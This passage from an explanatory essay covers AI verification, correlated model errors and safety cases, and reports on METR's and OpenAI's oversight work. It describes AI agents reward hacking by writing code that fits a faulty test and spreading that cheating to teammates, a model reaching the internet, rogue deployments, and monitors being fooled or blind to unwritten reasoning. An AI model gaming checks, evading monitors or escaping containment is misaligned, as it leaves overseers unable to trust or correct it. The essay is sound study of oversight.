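The verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by *a*/*r*, here 1/100, for any model, so capability and checking reinforce each other. A model that is right 90% of the time would need a much better verifier, or much more capability, to reach one wrong answer in 10,000. The top row shows the risk of using a weak model with many attempts, since half of the accepted answers are wrong even though the verifier catches 99% of errors.

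Rejecting correct answers also matters. If the verifier rejects half of them, *a*/*r* doubles, and the 1.0% in the middle row becomes 2.0%.

Retrying until something passes doesn't change these figures if every task is equally hard. But real tasks differ, and on a task the model can't do, the only answers that can pass are wrong ones. Suppose the verifier has a fixed flaw, such as a missing test, and 1% of wrong answers happen to exploit it. The model has a 50% chance per attempt on 90 tasks out of 100 and no chance on the other ten:

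| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 96% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10.9% |

Going from one attempt to ten is worthwhile because it doubles the number of finished tasks. After that, nearly all the additional accepted answers are wrong. These attempts don't use information from earlier rejections. An agent that learns from each rejection would find the flaw in the check sooner, as would a model being trained to pass it, which is how test scores come to overstate useful work.

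Checking an output twice helps with only some kinds of verifier error. If the verifier lets 1% of wrong answers through at random, perhaps because a tired reviewer skims a page, a second independent check cuts that to 0.01%. If wrong answers get through because a test is missing, running the same tests again will let the same ones through.

### Votes and AI reviewers

When developers can't check an output mechanically, they often ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, or have one model review another's work. Both methods depend on the models failing on different questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

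*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time on a benchmark of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select that answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

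Two studies measured shared errors on a much larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models on two leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

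The cause of these shared errors is unclear. Models may make them because they learn from similar text, or because some questions have a tempting wrong option. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) adds that mistakes in the answer key would look like shared errors, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

More similar errors do not mean more joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relevant formula for two models judging the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

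*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 7.2% of false claims get past both, so the second model catches almost two thirds of the first one's errors. If two better models each accept 5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, only 2.6% get past both, but the second model catches less than half of the first one's errors. The better pair is safer because each model is more accurate, even though the second model's review is less useful.

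Picking a reviewer from another company's models is a common precaution. Gorbett and colleagues tested it on 15 open models and found that the reviewer's accuracy mattered more than its family. They used two methods of reading a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

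Another proposed check needs no answer key. A user asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't catch two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is the kind of mistake a careful model is most likely to make.

Adding voters runs into a limit. For yes-or-no questions, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains however many models vote. If each is right with probability α and the correlation between the underlying tendencies to err is ρ, the floor is

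Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 leaves a floor of 12%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.78 among 67 models on mathematics questions, which would put the floor at 17%, barely better than the 20% error rate of a single model.

Even that calculation may be too optimistic. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 5.2% of questions, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. That shared failure rate is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predict, although it amounts to only 17 questions.

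Choosing a varied panel helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions. Users can also adjust the voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows how to set the number of votes required according to whether a false acceptance or a false rejection does more harm. For example, a bank might require a unanimous vote to release a payment if wrongly releasing it would do more harm than wrongly blocking it.

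### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also pick up errors from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the faulty test.

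Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents who cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat wrote their own code instead of copying the teammate's line by line.

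The faulty test is a verifier with a fixed flaw, and in this experiment each wrong answer it accepted led to more wrong answers. To improve the checking, Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read that record cheated anyway. The arithmetic above treats the model's error rate as fixed, but here the rate was about five times that of agents working alone, so the reviewer had far more cheating to catch.

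Cheating also spread when nobody marked anything as accepted. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed a cheat as accepted, and in one experiment 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

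These results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. In most cases the first cheat was planted, and all the experiments used problems that an honest agent couldn't pass. How often agents copy cheats in ordinary work is unknown. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

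### Human reviewers

A person can notice that a test is wrong or that a report answers the wrong question, which few automatic checks can do, but human checking takes time. Suppose a task takes someone an hour, checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the person redoes the task from scratch if the attempt is bad. The average time per task is 45 minutes with an agent that is right half the time, 21 minutes with one that is right 90% of the time, and just under 16 minutes at 99%. Even a perfect agent would leave the 15 minutes of checking, so the only way to save more time is to check less, which means trusting the model.

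Some outputs take much longer to check than that. OpenAI recruited the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to examine its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and he brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that the first version was unreadable and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. A month after the announcement, the three had not published a report. When an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős in May, mathematicians also had to digest and clean up the proof before it was convincing, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

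Human reviewers also miss errors. László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before the mathematician Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, even though a famous result gets about the best human review there is. METR roughly estimated that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. A reviewer that reliable would match the 1% verifier in the first table, but only on trivial judgements.

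As the work gets harder, reviewers get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer might accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, because the wrong ones look plausible. If the model is right 90% of the time, 6.9% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 10% before review. If the reviewer accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the error rate would stay at 10%. Training could make this worse if it rewards a model for winning reviewers' approval, because a persuasive wrong answer would get the same reward as a right one.

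One response is to make the output easier to judge. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes simpler refutations of the hypothesis that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted within two days of the announcements. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. A developer could encourage a model to simplify its output in the same way, by rewarding short arguments or code that a colleague can follow. This takes some effort, but it saves reviewers effort each time they read the output.

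### Sorting tasks by their checks

Whether checking can replace trust depends on the task more than on the model:

| Work | Available check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the factors of a number | Multiply them | Almost nothing |
| Proving a formal theorem | Run a proof checker | The statement may not say what people meant |
| Writing code that comes with tests | Run the tests | Security holes, untidy code, untested inputs |
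| Answering a factual question with a source | Read the source | The source may be wrong or incomplete |
| Writing a research plan or a report | Ask an expert to read it | Anything the expert can't judge |

For tasks in the first two rows, a buyer can mostly ignore how often the model fails and compare models on capability and price. For tasks in the last row, the buyer depends on the model nearly as much as if there were no check. Much commercial work falls between these rows, and better tests can move a task up the table.

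The same job can also produce some claims that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. If an agent reports a bug and supplies an input that crashes the program, anyone can confirm it in seconds. Confirming a report that there are no bugs may take longer than the original search, so someone who relies on that report is trusting the agent to have searched thoroughly.

The check also has to happen before the output takes effect. A company can test an agent's database change on a copy and discard the copy if something breaks. It can't test a payment or an email to a customer this way, so it has to check those before they are sent.

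## How evidence is assembled into a case for relying on a system

An online shop that wants an AI agent to pay refunds unattended can't check each payment first, and no single test would justify relying on the agent, so the shop has to combine several kinds of evidence. Engineers do this with a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's safety case for a new software release is one example. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

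A safety case begins with a top claim about a particular use of a system. Its writers divide this claim into sub-claims and look for doubts that could defeat each one. They also give evidence for each sub-claim and explain why that evidence is enough. This explanation is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which evidence sits directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

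### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose the shop receives 100 refund requests a day, each for at most $100, and wants the agent to decide them for three months. The top claim might be that wrong payments will cost less than $30,000 in that time and that the agent will wrongly refuse very few customers.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it | Support from a high capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
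| The agent decides fewer than 1 request in 1,000 wrongly | 2,995 randomly chosen requests with no wrong decision | The mix of requests changes after Christmas | Some |
| Rewording a request doesn't change the decision | Several hundred requests, each in five wordings | Customers write in ways nobody tried | A little |
| Customers can't trick the agent into paying | Attempts by paid testers | A trick the testers missed | Very little |
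| The agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day | Inspection and tests of the payment software | Someone switches the limit off | None |
| Staff notice a breakdown within five days | Wrong decisions planted among the real ones | Wrong decisions that look right | None |
| The system in service is the one the shop tested | Records of the model version, instructions and tools | The supplier updates the model | None |

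A score of 95% on customer-service tasks is a good reason to start the trials, because an agent that scored 60% would almost certainly fail them. The score can't replace the trials, since 95% could mean 50 wrong decisions in 1,000. It is even less informative about how the agent would handle reworded tasks. The most robust agent in the Princeton study still lost about 4% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded its tasks, and the shop wants an error rate of 0.1%.

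Suppose staff monitor the agent by checking 50 random decisions a day. If it starts to get 1 in 100 wrong, they have about a 40% chance of seeing an error on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. If it gets 1 in 20 wrong, the chance on the first day is 92%. These figures assume that staff recognise every error in the decisions they check.

The daily limit then caps the shop's losses at $25,000 over five days, even if every payment is wrong. Ordinary mistakes at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would add about nine wrong decisions over three months, or at most $900. The $25,000 cap holds however unreliable the agent is, as long as the payment software enforces the limit and staff stop the agent in time. But the limit doesn't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. That part of the top claim depends on the trials, unless the shop lets customers appeal to a person.

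Companies sometimes leave safeguards off without noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During those months, any argument that assumed the filters covered that traffic was wrong, however good the filters were. For the same reason, the shop would need to test its payment limit regularly.

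### Arguments from inability

If the refund agent had no access to payments, the shop wouldn't need evidence about its judgement. A system that can't cause a particular harm needs no other assurance against it, so for a harm such as large-scale hacking, low capability can be the whole safety case.

Once a model is able to break into well-protected computers, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks that ability. The model might never break into one, but the developer now has to show that from the model's behaviour, its safeguards or the monitoring around it. Growth in capability therefore removes one of the simplest arguments for safety, and the remaining arguments are harder to make.

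Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

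An inability argument can become hard to support while it is still true. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't use the results to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In the tests, the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

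Those mistakes would be a problem for anyone using Mythos 5 for research, but here they were reassuring because they supported the inability argument. Fixing them would make the model more useful but would weaken that argument.

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, relied partly on a narrower kind of inability. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so this argument, too, would soon need replacing.

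### METR's review of Anthropic's February case

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument's main premise was that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

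Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, examined the survey and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer even if they had each put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

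Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, but the original report counted all 16 as agreeing that the model fell short. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It noted that following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the result. Employees also knew from the survey's title and wording that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a more dangerous level.

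METR doubted that employees could judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR also found a gap in the argument, since AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR had made a similar point in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, saying it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is useful for deciding whether to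 keep using a model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

By August, Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk had weakened. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, notes that Anthropic still rated this risk "low" but with noticeably less conviction. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

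Outside readers had little chance to judge for themselves. An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the August report's section on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. The review contained no redactions, but it was based only on the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR saw far more for its November assessment, which Anthropic heavily redacted.

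*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what redaction can hide. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster.

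### OpenAI's staged reviews

On 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper called for structured safety documentation, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

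OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and set different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model must now pass a review before it moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

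Like the shop's daily payment limit, these measures are meant to restrict the damage even if the model behaves badly. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order, so a safety case also needs evidence about how quickly people or monitors notice a problem. Containment also depends more on the model's capability than a payment limit does, because a stronger model may be better at finding a way out. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. This is a sensible check against models of similar ability, but the next model may find a hole that they missed.

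### Evidence from inside the model

Developers currently learn a lot about why a model acts as it does by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR found that the most advanced models it studied in early 2026 needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that read this reasoning was likely to work. To test Anthropic's monitors, a METR researcher spent several weeks at the company acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately.

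This is another inability argument, since it assumes that the model can't plan anything complicated without writing it down. This argument is also weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

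Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is doing from its internal activity. If they could fully explain a network's mechanisms, they could inspect it for unwanted goals. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards such a full explanation for years, but on 3 December it described a shift to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

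The less ambitious tools work to some extent. Anthropic's team can translate some internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A safety case can use an imperfect monitor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 10,000 and a monitor catches 90% of those runs. Misbehaviour then goes undetected in 1 run out of 100,000. But if the monitor also flags 1% of normal runs, a million runs produce about 10,000 false alarms and 90 real ones, and somebody has to tell them apart. The 90% figure would also need evidence. Researchers can plant misbehaviour and count how much the monitor finds, but misbehaviour that arises naturally may look different inside the model.

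### Confirmation bias and vague confidence

People who write a safety case usually want to use the system, and may look for evidence that supports the answer they already favour. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could present one convincing case and then stop testing.

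Feakins and colleagues reply that these complaints apply more to recent AI safety cases than to established practice, in which engineers start the safety case during design and update it until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Most published work on AI safety cases instead focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release. OpenAI plans to require documentation before training continues, which addresses part of that criticism.

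The reply shows that safety cases can be done well, but not that companies competing to release models will do so. Anthropic's survey illustrates the problem, even if nobody intended to bias it. METR's review also illustrates the usual remedy of having someone with no stake in the answer attack the argument. The review worked because Anthropic had written its argument down in enough detail to criticise. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that this kind of explicit argument can help show decision-makers whether a model is safe.

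Vague statements of confidence are a harder problem to fix. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in a model is "very unlikely". It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the models' actual training, and an alignment assessment. It rates the supporting claims in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Four independent lines of evidence that each halved the odds of misalignment would together cut them by a factor of 16, but the reduction might be much closer to a factor of 2 if a model could defeat all four by hiding its behaviour.

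Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its case, along with the chance that models recognise tests more often than it believes. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR thought this might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

Putting numbers on each sub-claim would at least expose weak arguments. If the shop's six sub-claims were independent and the top claim needed all of them, being 95% sure of each would make the shop only 74% sure of the top claim. To be 95% sure of the top claim, it would need to be more than 99% sure of each sub-claim. For the trials alone, raising confidence from 95% to 99% would take 4,603 clean decisions instead of 2,995.

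Nobody can justify a precise probability for something like hidden misalignment, and aviation regulators also chose not to put a failure rate on software faults. But a rough range would still give readers more information than a word. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, readers couldn't tell whether its estimate had risen by half or tenfold.

### What law and standards require

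Neither California's law on frontier AI nor the European Union's AI Act sets a maximum failure rate for AI agents. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

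The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets both sets of rules. These rules concern catastrophes, so a developer could comply with them and still sell an agent that gets one refund in 20 wrong.

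The AI Act comes closer to ordinary reliability in its rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring but not deciding refunds for a shop. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Providers must also test the system against thresholds they set in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit scoring.

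Technical standards differ in what they require. IEC 61508 sets numerical failure limits for safety equipment. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case but no particular failure rate. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate is not evidence that any one agent works.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future regulation. OpenAI has backed two California bills relevant to who would check safety cases. SB 813 concerns independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 concerns standards for AI auditors.

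For now, a shop with a refund agent mostly has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough. If it decides badly, it may have to pay for the agent's mistakes, as Air Canada did for its chatbot's.
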